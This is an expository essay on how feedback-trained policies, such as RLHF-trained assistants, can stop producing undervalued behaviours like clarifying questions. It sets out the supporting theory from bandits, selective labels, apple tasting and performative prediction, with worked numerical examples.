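# Feedback-trained policies that stop producing the behaviors needed to correct themselves

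## How a policy can stop the feedback that would correct it

A policy is a rule, learned or fixed, that gives the probability of each action in each situation. A bank's rule for granting loans and a language model that answers users' messages are both policies. Many policies learn from feedback on their own output. A person or a program scores the output, and training makes high-scoring behavior more frequent and low-scoring behavior rarer. If early scores wrongly mark a good behavior as bad, the policy produces it less often, so there are fewer new scores that could reveal the mistake. Once the behavior disappears, the mistake can last as long as the policy trains only on its own output.

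A user asks an assistant built on a language model who won the football final last year, and "football" could mean two different sports. The assistant can ask which one the user means, or pick one and answer. Suppose asking is the better response, the assistant at first asks in 10% of such cases, and the first few raters who see a clarifying question score it badly. (A rater is any person, model or automatic check that scores the output.) Training lowers the 10% to 3%, then to a small fraction of 1%. After that, raters see almost only direct answers. They may well penalize a wrong guess, but most of the probability that training takes from that guess goes to responses that are already common, which are other guesses.

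Bad early ratings of this kind are plausible. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, point out that annotators usually see the conversation so far and rank only candidates for the next turn. A clarifying question then looks incomplete because its benefit comes a turn later. Zhang and colleagues speculate that this is why assistants so often assume one meaning, and they propose that annotators answer the question and read the assistant's next reply before judging. Ratings can also depend on who gives them. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, removed the least consistent annotators from rating data, and the majority verdict on whether a response was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts.

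### The loop in language-model training

The cycle has four steps: sample responses from the policy, rate them, update the policy toward the better-rated ones, and sample again from the updated policy. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known version for language models. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes it in three stages. Developers first train a language model, the policy, to follow requests. They then collect human preferences between responses and train a second network, the reward model, to predict those preferences by giving each response a single score. Finally, the policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to score higher.

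Under the standard reward model, a rater prefers response A to response B with probability 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A))), where r(A) and r(B) are the responses' scores. If A scores 1 point higher, raters prefer it about 73% of the time, a fairly mild preference. The last stage of training then maximizes the score minus a penalty for straying from a reference model, a frozen earlier copy of the assistant. Lambert shows that the best policy for this objective multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by e^(r/β), where β is the strength of the penalty, and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one.

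Under that formula, even a mild preference for direct answers can nearly eliminate questions. Suppose the reference model asks a question 10% of the time, every direct answer scores 1 point more than a question, and β is 0.1. The odds of asking, initially 1 to 9, are multiplied by e^(−10), so the optimal policy asks about once in 200,000 cases. With β at 0.05, it asks less than once in four billion. Training may not reach this optimum, but it moves toward it, and the penalty slows the loss of the behavior without preventing it.

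A fixed reward model also makes correction harder. If the assistant asks a question late in training, the reward model gives it the same low score as before, and no person reviews it. Correction has to wait until developers collect new ratings. They usually collect these on-policy, meaning on examples generated by the policy in training, and by then those examples may not include any questions.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a newer method, replaces the reward model with an automatic check. The check compares a mathematical answer with the known one, or runs code against tests, and returns a positive reward for a correct result and zero otherwise. A correct solution that the model finds by chance gets its proper score at once, which removes one source of lasting error. But the check can score only what the model writes, and a check that looks for a final answer gives a clarifying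 question zero, regardless of what the question would have led to.

Both methods often use group sampling, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced under the name Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model produces several rollouts for the same prompt, each a complete response or sequence of actions sampled during training. The algorithm then subtracts the group's average score from each rollout's score. The original version also divides the result by the spread of the scores. If correct rollouts score 1, failed ones score 0, and two of eight are correct, the average is 0.25, so the correct ones get +0.75 and the others −0.25 before any such division. If all eight fail, every difference is zero and the group provides no training signal.

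For the assistant, the composition of the group matters as much as the scores. If it asks a question 10% of the time, a group of eight responses contains no question 43% of the time; if it asks 1% of the time, the figure is 92%. Such a group only compares direct answers with one another, so it can't show whether a question would have scored higher. *CIGPO* (2026) documents the extreme case, in a model that learned to answer questions by reading evidence over several turns. Every rollout came to violate the required format, and the check correctly gave each one the same penalty of −2.0. Because the sample contained no better rollout to move toward, the learning signal fell to exactly zero and the model could not recover.

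### Three conditions for a lasting error

The error lasts when three conditions hold together:

1. The feedback undervalues a good behavior.
2. The low value makes the policy produce the behavior less.
3. Feedback comes only from what the policy produces.

The loop breaks if any one of these conditions is missing. If the early ratings are accurate, there is nothing to correct. If the policy keeps asking questions at a fixed rate regardless of the scores, it keeps collecting ratings. And feedback on examples from elsewhere, such as conversations written by people, can show the value of a question that the assistant no longer asks. *Interventions in Closed-Loop Learning* (2026) tested the use of outside examples on a policy stuck in unsuccessful behavior. More ordinary training did not help. Training the policy first to imitate targeted examples did, if there were enough of them, and the policy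 continued to succeed when ordinary training resumed.

This assumes that later ratings would be better than the early ones. If raters dislike clarifying questions because they see only one turn, they will still dislike them after a thousand more ratings. Correcting the assistant then requires a better rating method, such as the one Zhang and colleagues propose. Poor ratings and missing samples can also occur together, since a developer who improves the rating method after the assistant has stopped asking clarifying questions will have none to rate.

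Overestimates are easier to correct than underestimates. Suppose that, on a scale from 0 to 1, a direct answer is truly worth 0.6 and a question 0.8, but early ratings lead to estimates of 0.7 and 0.5. The assistant then gives thousands of direct answers, and if raters are right on average, their scores lower the estimate for direct answers from 0.7 to 0.6. The estimate for questions still rests on the same few ratings and stays at 0.5. Because 0.6 is still higher than 0.5, the assistant keeps giving direct answers. It would have a reason to go back to asking questions only if direct answers turned out to be worth less than 0.5.

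In *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) write that when developers gather feedback for RLHF from the policy's own samples, features with overestimated rewards become more common in the data and features with underestimated rewards disappear. Errors become hard to correct once the policy stops generating diverse alternatives. The paper classes the problem as tractable, meaning that better practice within RLHF could deal with it. Overrated behaviors get more chances to be corrected than underrated ones, but judges may still miss what is wrong with them. Casper and colleagues cite a study by Saunders and colleagues in which people overlooked more than half of the critical errors in a model's summaries.

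### Very rare and impossible

A language model rarely gives a response a probability of exactly zero. The formula that turns its internal scores into probabilities gives every possible next word a probability above zero, although some sampling settings exclude the least likely words. By contrast, a bank that declines every applicant below a cutoff never lends to them, so it will never collect repayment records for them.

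In training, a behavior that almost never occurs can be little different from one that never does. If an assistant asks a question once in a million cases, 100,000 rated samples contain 0.1 questions on average, and there is a 90% chance that they contain none. It takes about three million samples to have a 95% chance of seeing even one. A behavior is extinguished, in this sense, when it is so improbable that the feedback process is not expected to sample it. This depends on the number of samples, since the same assistant would ask about ten questions in ten million.

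Even if the behavior did appear once, that would provide little evidence. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) proves that when only a rare success earns any reward, the strength of the learning signal in a single sample, relative to its noise, is at most the square root of the probability of success. If that probability is one in a million, the ratio is at most one in a thousand.

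*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026) shows most clearly how much a larger budget can do. The researchers trained small language models from scratch on text records of a puzzle game. A key usually opens a chest, but sometimes the lock has changed and only a hammer works, so after two failures with the key the hammer is the better choice. They controlled how often the records showed this switch. When it appeared in 1 of 23 such decisions, 9 of 10 training runs with small groups learned it. At 1 in 232 or rarer, none of 90 runs did. Training instead removed between a quarter and a half of the hammer's already small probability, because the key kept earning rewards and the models almost never tried the hammer.

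They then repeated the 1-in-232 case with four and eight times as many attempts, and 15 of 20 runs learned the switch. The number of groups expected to contain at least one winning use of the hammer predicted whether a run would succeed. A run had a 10% chance with about 10 such groups, a 50% chance with 35, and a 90% chance with 80. The exact figures are specific to this game and to models of at most 85 million parameters. Use of the hammer was also rare from the start, and the reward for it was always correct, so the experiment isolates the effect of rarity from that of the misleading early ratings.

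One of its results counts against a strict reading of the third condition. In one run, the model never tried the hammer on a particular obstacle during training, yet its probability of switching to the hammer there rose by 93 percentage points, because it had learned from the other obstacles to try the other tool after a failure. A behavior that is never sampled can evidently come back if the policy treats it as a case of a broader behavior that is still sampled. Similarly, an assistant that keeps asking about ambiguous code requests might remain able to ask about football.

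### When the behavior deserved to disappear

Feedback training is mostly meant to make behaviors disappear. An assistant should stop insulting users, even though raters then have no insults left to rate. Casper and colleagues give a subtler example, an assistant that is 90% sure the answer to a question is "yes". Saying "probably" every time is better than saying "yes" 90% of the time and "no" 10% of the time, so the loss of variety here is an improvement.

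When a policy stops asking clarifying questions, the loss is harmful if requests are ambiguous but harmless if they are already clear, since asking would waste the user's time. The training data contain no questions in either case, so telling the two apart requires information from outside the policy's output. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026), for example, uses labels that mark each request as ambiguous or clear, partly because its reward for good questions gives no signal when a rollout contains none.

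### Three bodies of theory

Bandit theory studies a learner that chooses repeatedly among options and sees only the result of the option it chose. RLHF usually has this form, with each option being a whole response. The theory provides the concept of exploration, which means choosing an option partly to learn from its result. It also makes it possible to calculate exactly how often a learner that doesn't explore settles permanently on a worse option.

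Work on selective labels studies institutions whose data record outcomes only for cases that received one of the possible decisions. A lender, for example, learns about repayment only from loans it made, and bail and hiring decisions have the same structure. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (Wei, 2020) analyzes the simplest case, in which all applicants share one unknown success rate. The lender knows only how many outcomes it has seen and how many were successes. A rejection changes neither number, so if the lender's rule is to reject at the current numbers, it will reject every later applicant.

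Wei shows that this can still be the right rule. If future gains count for less than present ones, the optimal lender accepts for as long as the expected benefit of continuing is positive, then stops for good. It is more lenient when it has seen few outcomes, because each new one then provides more information. Some such lenders will stop after a run of bad luck and be wrong permanently, a risk they take to avoid the cost of further trials. If the goal is instead the best average over an unlimited future, with no discounting, the optimal policy keeps some probability of accepting whatever outcomes it has seen.

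Performative prediction is prediction that changes the outcomes or data on which it is later judged. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021) distinguish stable models from optimal ones. A stable model is the best one for the data its own use generates, so retraining returns the same model. An optimal model performs best after accounting for how each model changes its data. A model can be stable without being optimal. Our assistant could be in that position, where retraining on its own conversations would not improve its answers even though asking a question would have served users better.

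### Why the evidence is hard to get

The training records will give a developer little evidence that the assistant has stopped asking useful questions, and they may even look reassuring. With the values used above, the average rating rises from 0.59 to 0.60 as the assistant stops asking the questions that raters scored poorly. If raters had judged correctly, an assistant that always asked would have earned 0.8.

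Researchers who have a model's weights can at least compute the probability of a given response directly. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues did so because some of the actions they studied had a probability near 1 in 100,000, and sampling would almost never have shown them. This probability measures how rare a behavior has become, but to learn the behavior's value, someone must still produce it by other means and have it judged, which requires knowing what to look for. According to Lambert, the developers of the most complex models have not released full details of how they train them, so outsiders can seldom compare such a model before and after the feedback that may have changed it.

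## Proofs about learners that always pick the option that looks best

In a multi-armed bandit problem, a learner has a fixed set of options, called arms, each with an average reward that the learner does not know. In each round, it picks one arm and receives a reward. The assistant from the previous section fits this description if its two arms are asking a clarifying question and answering directly, and a rater's approval counts as a reward of 1 and disapproval as 0.

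Regret measures how much reward a learner misses by not always picking the best arm. If μ* is the best arm's average reward, regret after T rounds is μ* × T minus the expected sum of the average rewards of the arms the learner picked. If raters approve of 80% of questions and 60% of direct answers, each direct answer adds 0.2 to regret. A learner that keeps picking the worse arm at a steady rate has linear regret, which grows in proportion to T. If the learner settles on the better arm, its regret per round shrinks toward zero.

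### A run of bad luck that becomes permanent

A greedy learner always picks the arm with the best average so far. Suppose it starts by trying each arm twice, asking two questions and giving two answers, and raters disapprove of each question with probability 0.2 and each answer with probability 0.4. They disapprove of both questions and approve of at least one answer with probability (0.2 × 0.2) × (1 − 0.4 × 0.4) = 0.04 × 0.84, or about 3.4%. In that case the learner never asks again, because asking has an average of 0 and the approved answer keeps the average for answering above 0.

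The 3.4% is a lower bound, because the learner can get stuck in other ways. With probability 11.5%, raters approve of one of the two questions and both of the answers. The learner then keeps answering as long as the average for answers stays above 0.5. Approvals of answers start two ahead of disapprovals, and the chance that this lead ever disappears is (0.4/0.6)², or 4/9. In the other 5/9 of cases, the learner answers forever. That adds 6.4 percentage points, for a total of almost 10%.

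A stuck learner loses 200,000 approvals over a million rounds. Averaged over all learners, the 3.4% path alone accounts for a loss of about 6,700 approvals over those million rounds, and this loss doubles when the number of rounds doubles.

More starting data makes this particular accident much rarer. With ten tries of each arm, the chance that all ten questions fail is one in ten million. But Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2023), in *Bandit Social Learning*, proved that greedy learners fail far more often than such runs of zeros would suggest. They model customers who each read all earlier reviews and then buy the product that looks better, so that the crowd as a whole acts as a greedy learner. If each of two products starts with N reviews, and the gap between their true values is smaller than about 1/√N, the probability that every later customer buys the worse one is at least of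 order 1/√N. For larger gaps, the guaranteed probability shrinks exponentially with N times the square of the gap. A larger starting sample therefore protects mainly against large mistakes. (The theorem needs more than two starting reviews per product, so it does not cover the example above.)

The failure also occurs when customers don't judge products by their average ratings alone. Banihashem and colleagues let each customer judge a product by any number within √(η/n) of its average rating, where n is the number of reviews and η is a fixed measure of caution or optimism. The probability of permanent failure falls exponentially as η rises, but it does not depend on T, so regret remains linear. Pessimists, who judge each product by the bottom of its range, fail about as often as greedy customers. A few optimists can help a great deal, because they buy products with few reviews and everyone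 else then reads their reviews.

### When results from one arm reveal the value of another

In the example, ratings of answers carry no information about questions, but learners often know more about how their options are related. *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (Slivkins, Xu and Zuo, 2025) works out which kinds of knowledge are enough for a greedy learner to succeed. The learner starts with a list of possible worlds, each specifying the average reward of every arm. In each round it finds the world that best fits the rewards so far and picks the arm that is best in that world.

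Suppose the list has two worlds, the first of which is real. Answering is worth 0.6 in both, while asking is worth 0.8 in the first and 0.4 in the second. If the early ratings point to the second world, the learner answers directly and earns an average of 0.6, just as it would in the second world. The second world is a decoy because its best option, answering, has the same average reward in both worlds but is worse than asking in the real one.

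Now suppose the learner knows instead that the two values add up to 1.4. Once it learns that answers are worth 0.6, it can work out that questions are worth 0.8, and it switches. Slivkins and colleagues call a problem self-identifiable if, for every inferior arm, knowing the arm's average reward is enough to show that it is inferior. This holds exactly when the problem has no decoy. The learner does not have to know which arm is best. In one of their examples, three arms are worth 2, 1 and 3 in the real world, 2, 3 and 1 in a second world, and 7, 6 and 5 in a third. A learner that finds the first arm to be worth 2 cannot tell whether the second or third arm is best, but it knows the first is inferior.

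Their main theorem is that in a self-identifiable problem, a greedy learner's regret grows at most in proportion to log T, whatever data it starts with. If there is a decoy and the learner starts with one try of each arm, there is some chance that it picks the decoy's best arm in every later round. The proof of failure combines two independent events: the starting rewards of the other arms happen to look as they would in the decoy world, and the running average of the decoy's best arm stays close to its true value forever. Each event has a positive probability, so their combination does too. That probability can be tiny, and the theorem doesn't establish how often a greedy learner will get stuck.

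The positive half of the theorem also gives little reason to favor greedy learning, because it holds for nearly any sensible learner. Slivkins and colleagues show that in a self-identifiable problem, such a learner achieves sublinear regret as long as it stops picking an arm once the data establish, with high confidence, what the arm is worth and that it is inferior.

Decoys exist for almost all problems in several standard families, including some with a simple structure. Suppose a response is either detailed or brief, and either formal or informal. Detail adds 0.5 to its value and brevity subtracts 0.5, while formality adds 0.2 and informality subtracts 0.2. A detailed, formal response is the best, at 0.7, and a detailed, informal one is worth 0.3. If the weights were instead 0.2 for detail and −0.1 for formality, a detailed, informal response would still be worth 0.3, but it would be the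 best option. A greedy learner that believes the second set of weights will keep writing detailed, informal responses, and their value will always match what it expects. Shared structure can still bring back an abandoned behavior, as it did in the puzzle game with the key and the hammer.

### Why more ratings of answers cannot correct the estimate for questions

The learner cannot rule out a decoy because the data it collects are equally likely in both worlds. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how well data from one probability distribution distinguish it from another. It is the average, over data drawn from the first distribution, of the logarithm of the first distribution's probability divided by the second's. It is zero when the two distributions are identical, as they are for the data this learner collects.

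Take two worlds that differ only in the value of asking, and run the same learner in both. The learner's record is the whole sequence of its choices and their ratings. To compare how probable a record is in the two worlds, multiply together one ratio for each choice and one for each rating:

- For a choice, the ratio is 1, because the learner applies the same rule to the same history in both worlds.
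- For the rating of an answer, the ratio is also 1, because answers are worth the same in both worlds.
- For the rating of a question, the ratio can differ from 1. On average its logarithm is d, the divergence between the two worlds' ratings of a single question.

Taking logarithms and averaging gives an identity:

divergence between the records = expected number of questions × d

*Achieving the Pareto Frontier of Regret Minimization and Best Arm Identification* (2021) states the general version, in which each arm contributes its expected number of tries times its divergence per try. *Gap Entropy and Almost Instance-Wise Optimal Best-Arm Identification* (2026) uses the same argument for normally distributed rewards with variance 1, where d is half the square of the gap between the two values.

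If the learner never asks, the right-hand side is zero, however many answers it has given. Its records then have the same distribution in both worlds, so no analysis of them can show which world is real.

The identity also gives a minimum number of tries. *On the Existence of a Complexity in Fixed Budget Bandit Identification* (2023) explains that no conclusion based on a record can separate two worlds better than the record itself does. In *On the Complexity of Best-Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandit Models*, Kaufmann, Cappé and Garivier (2014) use this to show that a procedure that is wrong with probability at most δ in either world needs on average at least ln(1/(2.4δ)) / d tries of the arm whose value is in doubt. For an error rate of 5%, the numerator is 2.12.

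Suppose the learner believes that questions are worth 0.5 when they are worth 0.8. Then d is 0.193, and the learner needs at least 11 questions on average to detect the error. If it believes 0.59 and the truth is 0.61, d is 0.00083 and the minimum is about 2,550. Answers are worth 0.6, so both errors make the learner wrongly rank questions below answers. The second error is 15 times smaller but takes over 200 times as many questions to detect, because the minimum grows roughly with the inverse square of the error.

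These figures are for tries of the doubtful arm, and the number of rounds can be much larger. An assistant that asks in one of every 1,000 cases needs 11,000 cases to collect 11 questions, and 2.55 million to collect 2,550. But the small error lowers the reward by only 0.01 per round, so it may not be worth correcting.

### Rules that buy the missing tries

A learner that wants to avoid permanent mistakes has to spend some rounds on arms that look inferior. Lai and Robbins proved that any learner that does well on all problems of a given kind must eventually have regret of at least a constant times log T after T rounds, and Kaufmann and colleagues derive the same result from their own inequality. For arms worth 0.8 and 0.6, the constant is 1.9. Over a million rounds, that amounts to about 130 direct answers and 26 lost approvals, compared with 200,000 lost approvals for a learner that is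 stuck on answering directly. The first two figures are only a rough guide, because the result concerns the limit of very large T and practical methods lose more.

The simplest rule is epsilon-greedy. With a small probability ε the learner picks an arm at random, and otherwise it picks the one with the best average. If ε is 5% and there are two arms, the arm that looks worse gets 2.5% of the rounds. At that rate, the learner asks 11 questions in about 440 rounds and 2,550 in about 102,000. This rule is easy to run and to check, but even after asking has clearly proved better, the learner still answers directly in 2.5% of rounds and loses 5,000 approvals per million rounds. Designers can reduce ε over time, but if they reduce it too quickly, the learner may not try each arm often enough.

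A learner that uses upper confidence bounds adds a bonus to each arm's average, larger for arms with fewer tries, and picks the arm with the highest total. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Algorithms in Multi-Armed Bandit with Many Arms* (Bayati, Hamidi and colleagues, 2020) uses a bonus of √(2 ln f(t) / n), where n is the number of times the learner has tried the arm, t is the current round and f(t) = 1 + t(ln t)². Suppose raters have disapproved of both of the learner's questions and approved of three of its five answers. In round 8, answering has a total of 0.60 + 1.20 = 1.80 and asking has 0 + 1.89 = 1.89, so the learner asks again. An arm's bonus shrinks each time the learner picks it and otherwise rises slowly, so no arm stays out of use forever. Customers with a fixed η lack this slow rise. Exploration bonuses for language models build on the same principle.

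Thompson sampling, a method from 1933, explores at random, but in proportion to the learner's uncertainty. The learner keeps a probability distribution for the value of each arm, draws one number from each distribution, and picks the arm with the highest draw. Suppose it starts by treating all approval rates as equally likely, then sees 0 of 2 approvals for questions and 1 of 2 for answers. It has a 20% chance of asking a question in the next round. If it then answers a hundred times and raters approve of 60 answers, the chance is still about 7%, because two bad ratings are weak evidence. Banihashem and colleagues note that both Thompson sampling and the standard upper-confidence method keep regret to order log T for a fixed gap, which is the best possible rate.

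### Feedback that comes only after a yes

In online learning theory, one-sided feedback like the lender's is called apple tasting. *Apple Tasting* (Raman, Subedi and colleagues, 2023) describes a learner that sees a series of apples and decides whether to taste or discard each one. Tasting a rotten apple and discarding a good one both count as mistakes, but the learner finds out whether an apple was good only by tasting it. A spam filter has the same problem if users never look in the spam folder.

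Raman and colleagues study the case where some rule from a known set classifies every apple correctly and an adversary chooses the apples. They prove that the number of mistakes the best learner makes over T apples either stays bounded, grows as √T, or grows as T. If the learner also found out whether discarded apples were good, the number could only stay bounded or grow as T, so the √T case exists because of the missing feedback.

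For an example of the middle category, suppose there are endless varieties of apple and exactly one is good. With full feedback, the learner could discard everything until it found out that it had thrown away a good apple, and would make only one mistake, but with one-sided feedback it would never find out. If exactly one variety is rotten instead, the problem is easy because the learner can taste everything and make only one mistake. One-sided feedback is therefore most harmful when good cases are rare, because the learner then has a reason to reject almost everything.

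The learner can still find the good variety, without randomness, by exploring on a schedule. It discards the first √T apples of each variety and then tastes one. With T = 10,000 apples, at most 100 varieties can appear 100 times, so the learner tastes at most 100 rotten apples and discards at most about 100 good ones. Chase and Mehalel (2024), in *Deterministic Apple Tasting*, extend the idea and prove that deterministic learners can succeed on every set of rules that randomized learners can handle, though for some sets they make more mistakes by a factor of √log T.

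Randomness helps more when no rule is perfect. If the best rule makes k mistakes, then for problems in the middle category the learner's mistakes grow roughly as k + √T with randomness and as √(kT) without it. For T = 10,000 apples and k = 100, that is about 200 mistakes with randomness and 1,000 without it, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

Some learners can also choose the order of their cases. *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (Devale, Phillips and Ramaswami, 2026) gives the example of a company that reads all its applications and then decides whom to interview next. Suppose every applicant above some unknown test score would do well and every applicant below it would not. If an adversary sends the applicants one at a time, the company's mistakes can grow in proportion to the number of applicants. If the company chooses the order, it can start with the highest score and work down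 until someone fails, so it makes only one mistake. For learners of this kind, Devale and colleagues find four possible growth rates for the number of mistakes: bounded, at most logarithmic, about √n, and n, where n is the number of cases. These learners still need to explore, and searching for a single good variety of apple still leads to about √n mistakes.

### When it is rational to let a possible error stand

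All of these rules give up reward now to gain information for later, which is not always worthwhile. In Wei's model of a lender, the decision depends on the weight of the future. The same model describes the assistant if it already knows that answers are worth 0.6. Compared with answering, asking a question then gains 0.4 if the rater approves and loses 0.6 if not. A discount factor γ makes each round count for γ times as much as the one before. In every state, the assistant can stop asking, which is worth zero from then on, or ask once more, which is worth the expected immediate gain plus γ times the expected value of the next state.

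Suppose the assistant starts with no ratings of questions and considers every approval rate equally likely. It then estimates the approval rate for questions at 0.5, below the 0.6 for answers, so a greedy learner would never ask. But if γ is 0.95, asking is better. The first question loses 0.1 on average compared with answering, but the rater approves it half the time. Approval raises the estimate to 2/3, and asking from then on is worth at least 1.33 more than answering.

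After two disapprovals the estimate is 0.25, and the next question loses 0.35 on average. Even if that question revealed the exact approval rate of questions, the expected benefit over all later rounds would be at most 0.12. The assistant should therefore stop asking, even though questions worth 0.8 would still get two disapprovals 4% of the time. With γ at 0.9999, it should keep asking. For example, it could ask ten more questions and continue only if the estimate then exceeded 0.6. On average, this plan loses at most 3.5 and gains about 27.

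In Wei's result for average reward without discounting, the lender never rules out accepting. This is the limit of the pattern, because a finite number of trials doesn't affect an average over an unlimited future. Delay doesn't affect that average either, and the theorem sets no minimum probability of accepting, so a policy could meet the condition and still take extremely long to correct an error. Heavy discounting is hard to justify for an assistant that handles millions of conversations, though a company that fills three positions a year may reasonably leave some of its doubts unresolved.

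### Exploration that costs nothing extra

Greedy learners often do well in practice, which seems to count against all these results. Exploration can also be expensive or unethical, as when a doctor would have to give a patient a treatment that looks inferior. *Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits* (Bastani, Bayati and Khosravi, 2017) shows that differences between the people a learner serves can make deliberate exploration unnecessary. In its model, the learner sees a list of each person's features, called the context, and an arm's reward is a weighted sum of those features, with weights the learner has to estimate.

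Suppose the assistant generally underestimates the value of asking questions but can see how ambiguous each request is. It still asks about the most ambiguous requests, because even its mistaken estimate ranks a question as the best option there. The ratings of those questions improve the estimated weights, which also corrects its estimates for other requests. Bastani and colleagues prove that with two arms, greedy learning achieves the best possible growth rate of regret if the contexts are diverse enough that the features still vary in every direction after any half of the context space is removed. Without this condition, a greedy learner may permanently stop choosing an arm.

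The correction depends on both the weighted sum and the diversity of contexts. Slivkins and colleagues examine a weaker assumption, that similar contexts and arms have similar rewards, and find decoys for almost all such problems, however diverse the contexts. Under this assumption, ratings of questions about very ambiguous requests provide little information about moderately ambiguous ones. A developer usually does not know in advance which assumption holds, so Bastani and colleagues propose Greedy-First, which starts greedy, tests whether its estimates are improving at the expected rate, and switches to a standard exploring method if they are not.

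A large number of arms can have a similar effect. Bayati and colleagues study problems with at least √T arms whose values are drawn at random from a common distribution. Trying every arm repeatedly is wasteful in these problems, and in their simulations greedy learning had lower regret than upper confidence bounds or Thompson sampling. If 100 arms have approval rates spread evenly between 0% and 100%, about ten are above 90%. Bad luck may lead the learner to drop several of these, but it will probably keep at least one. When rewards are either approval or disapproval, a greedy learner that starts from a random sample of about √T arms achieves the best possible growth rate of regret, up to logarithmic factors.

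This result limits how much total reward the learner loses, but the learner can still stop choosing any particular arm. That is harmless if the remaining arms are good substitutes. An assistant with a hundred ways of wording a direct answer will probably keep a good one, but if it can only find out which sport the user meant by asking, none of those answers can replace the question.

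## Proofs and simulations of models retrained on data they have shaped

In a bandit problem, the learner's choices determine which rewards it sees but do not change any arm's average reward. A deployed prediction model can also change the outcomes it predicts. A video platform predicts how long visitors will watch each video and shows the videos with the highest predictions most prominently, so a high prediction increases watch time. Some medical forecasts also help cause the outcomes they predict.

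Perdomo and colleagues describe performative prediction with a distribution map, which pairs each model with the data that would result from using it. Write Risk(a, b) for the average error of model a on the data that results from using model b. Then:

- Model m is performatively stable if Risk(m, m) ≤ Risk(a, m) for every other model a.
- Model m is performatively optimal if Risk(m, m) ≤ Risk(a, a) for every other model a.

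Stability compares all models on the data that m produced. Optimality compares each model on the data that it would itself produce.

Developers usually respond to changing data by retraining. They deploy a model, collect the resulting data, fit the best model for those data, and deploy that one. They can check whether a model is stable using only that model's data. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) points out that to check whether it is optimal, they would have to know how every other model would do on the data resulting from its own use.

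"Optimal" refers only to the chosen measure of error. Perdomo and colleagues give the example of a coin whose bias depends on the prediction, and the same formulas can describe two groups of borrowers. If the bank predicts that 50% of each group will repay, 70% of one group and 30% of the other do. Raising or lowering a group's prediction by 10 percentage points moves its actual repayment rate 2 points in the same direction. The stable model predicts 75% and 25%, which match the actual rates. The optimal model predicts 83% and 17%, while the actual rates are 77% and 23%. Its average squared error is still slightly lower, 0.183 instead of 0.188, because its exaggerated predictions make the outcomes more one-sided and therefore easier to predict.

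### When retraining converges, and to what

In 2020, Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ / β

Here, changing the model's parameters by a distance of 1 shifts the data by at most ε. The curvature γ measures how sharply the error rises as the parameters move away from their best values, and β measures how much a change in the data can change the slope of the error. The condition requires the data to react weakly compared with how sharply the error rises around the best parameters. Each round of retraining then multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. If that factor is 0.7, ten rounds remove at least 97% of the initial distance.

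When the model makes a single prediction and is trained on squared error, γ and β are equal, so the condition is that raising the prediction by 1 shifts outcomes by less than 1. Without such a condition, retraining may never settle. In one example, the outcome is 1 if the prediction is below 0.5 and 0 otherwise, so the retrained model alternates between 0 and 1 forever.

Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) proved in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that even when retraining converges, it can converge to the worst possible model. The formula in their example could describe a shop deciding what fraction of a shelf to give to a new product. Profit is the shelf space times customers' interest, minus half the square of the shelf space. Interest is 0.75 times the shelf space, because customers notice a product more when the shop displays more of it.

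With a full shelf, interest is 0.75 and profit is 0.25. A manager who treats interest as fixed at 0.75 calculates that cutting the shelf space to 0.75 would raise profit to 0.28. But the cut lowers interest to 0.56, and profit falls to 0.14. The manager expects the next cut to raise profit to 0.16, but profit falls to 0.08. As the cuts continue, the shelf space shrinks toward zero. At zero, nobody is interested in the product, so giving it no space is the best response to the data, even though this earns the least profit of any amount of shelf space and a full shelf would earn the most.

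The convergence condition holds in this example, since ε is 0.75 and γ/β is 1. Perdomo and colleagues also proved that stable and optimal models lie within 2Lε/γ of each other, where L is the fastest rate at which the error can change with the data. For the shop, this bound is 1.5, which rules nothing out because shelf space only ranges from 0 to 1. Miller and colleagues show that the trouble in this example starts once ε exceeds γ/2β, half the convergence threshold. Below that value, and under a further condition on how the data react, performative risk has only one minimum. A developer can then find the optimum by making small changes to the model and measuring how each version does in use, which is a form of exploration.

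### A signal that survives strong feedback

In the shop, interest depends only on shelf space. Most outcomes also depend on something the model does not influence, such as the quality of a video. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, calls this part the stable signal and proves that retraining can recover it even if the model's own influence is much stronger. In the simplest version,

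average watch time = signal strength × signal + feedback × prediction

Retraining minimizes the squared error plus a penalty times the square of the prediction, a technique known as regularization. This leads to the update rule

new prediction = (signal strength × signal + feedback × old prediction) / (1 + penalty)

For a video with a signal of 1, a signal strength of 0.2, feedback of 0.7 and no penalty, visitors watch for 0.2 even if the platform first predicts a watch time of 0, so the next prediction is 0.2. Watch time then rises to 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.34, and after that to 0.438. Retraining alone corrects the initial underestimate, because the predictions approach 0.2 / (1 − 0.7) ≈ 0.667, where prediction and outcome agree.

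If the feedback is 1.5, the predictions go 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.95 and grow without limit. A penalty of 1 halves each new prediction, so they go 0, 0.1, 0.175, 0.231 and approach 0.4. Retraining converges if the size of the feedback is less than 1 plus the penalty, so a large enough penalty makes it converge for any amount of feedback. A platform that only needs to rank its videos can instead rescale all predictions to a fixed overall size after each round. Hardt proves that this works for any positive feedback, though slowly if the feedback is strong. When the platform's ranking accounts for 90% of a click and quality for 10%, the remaining error shrinks by about a tenth per round.

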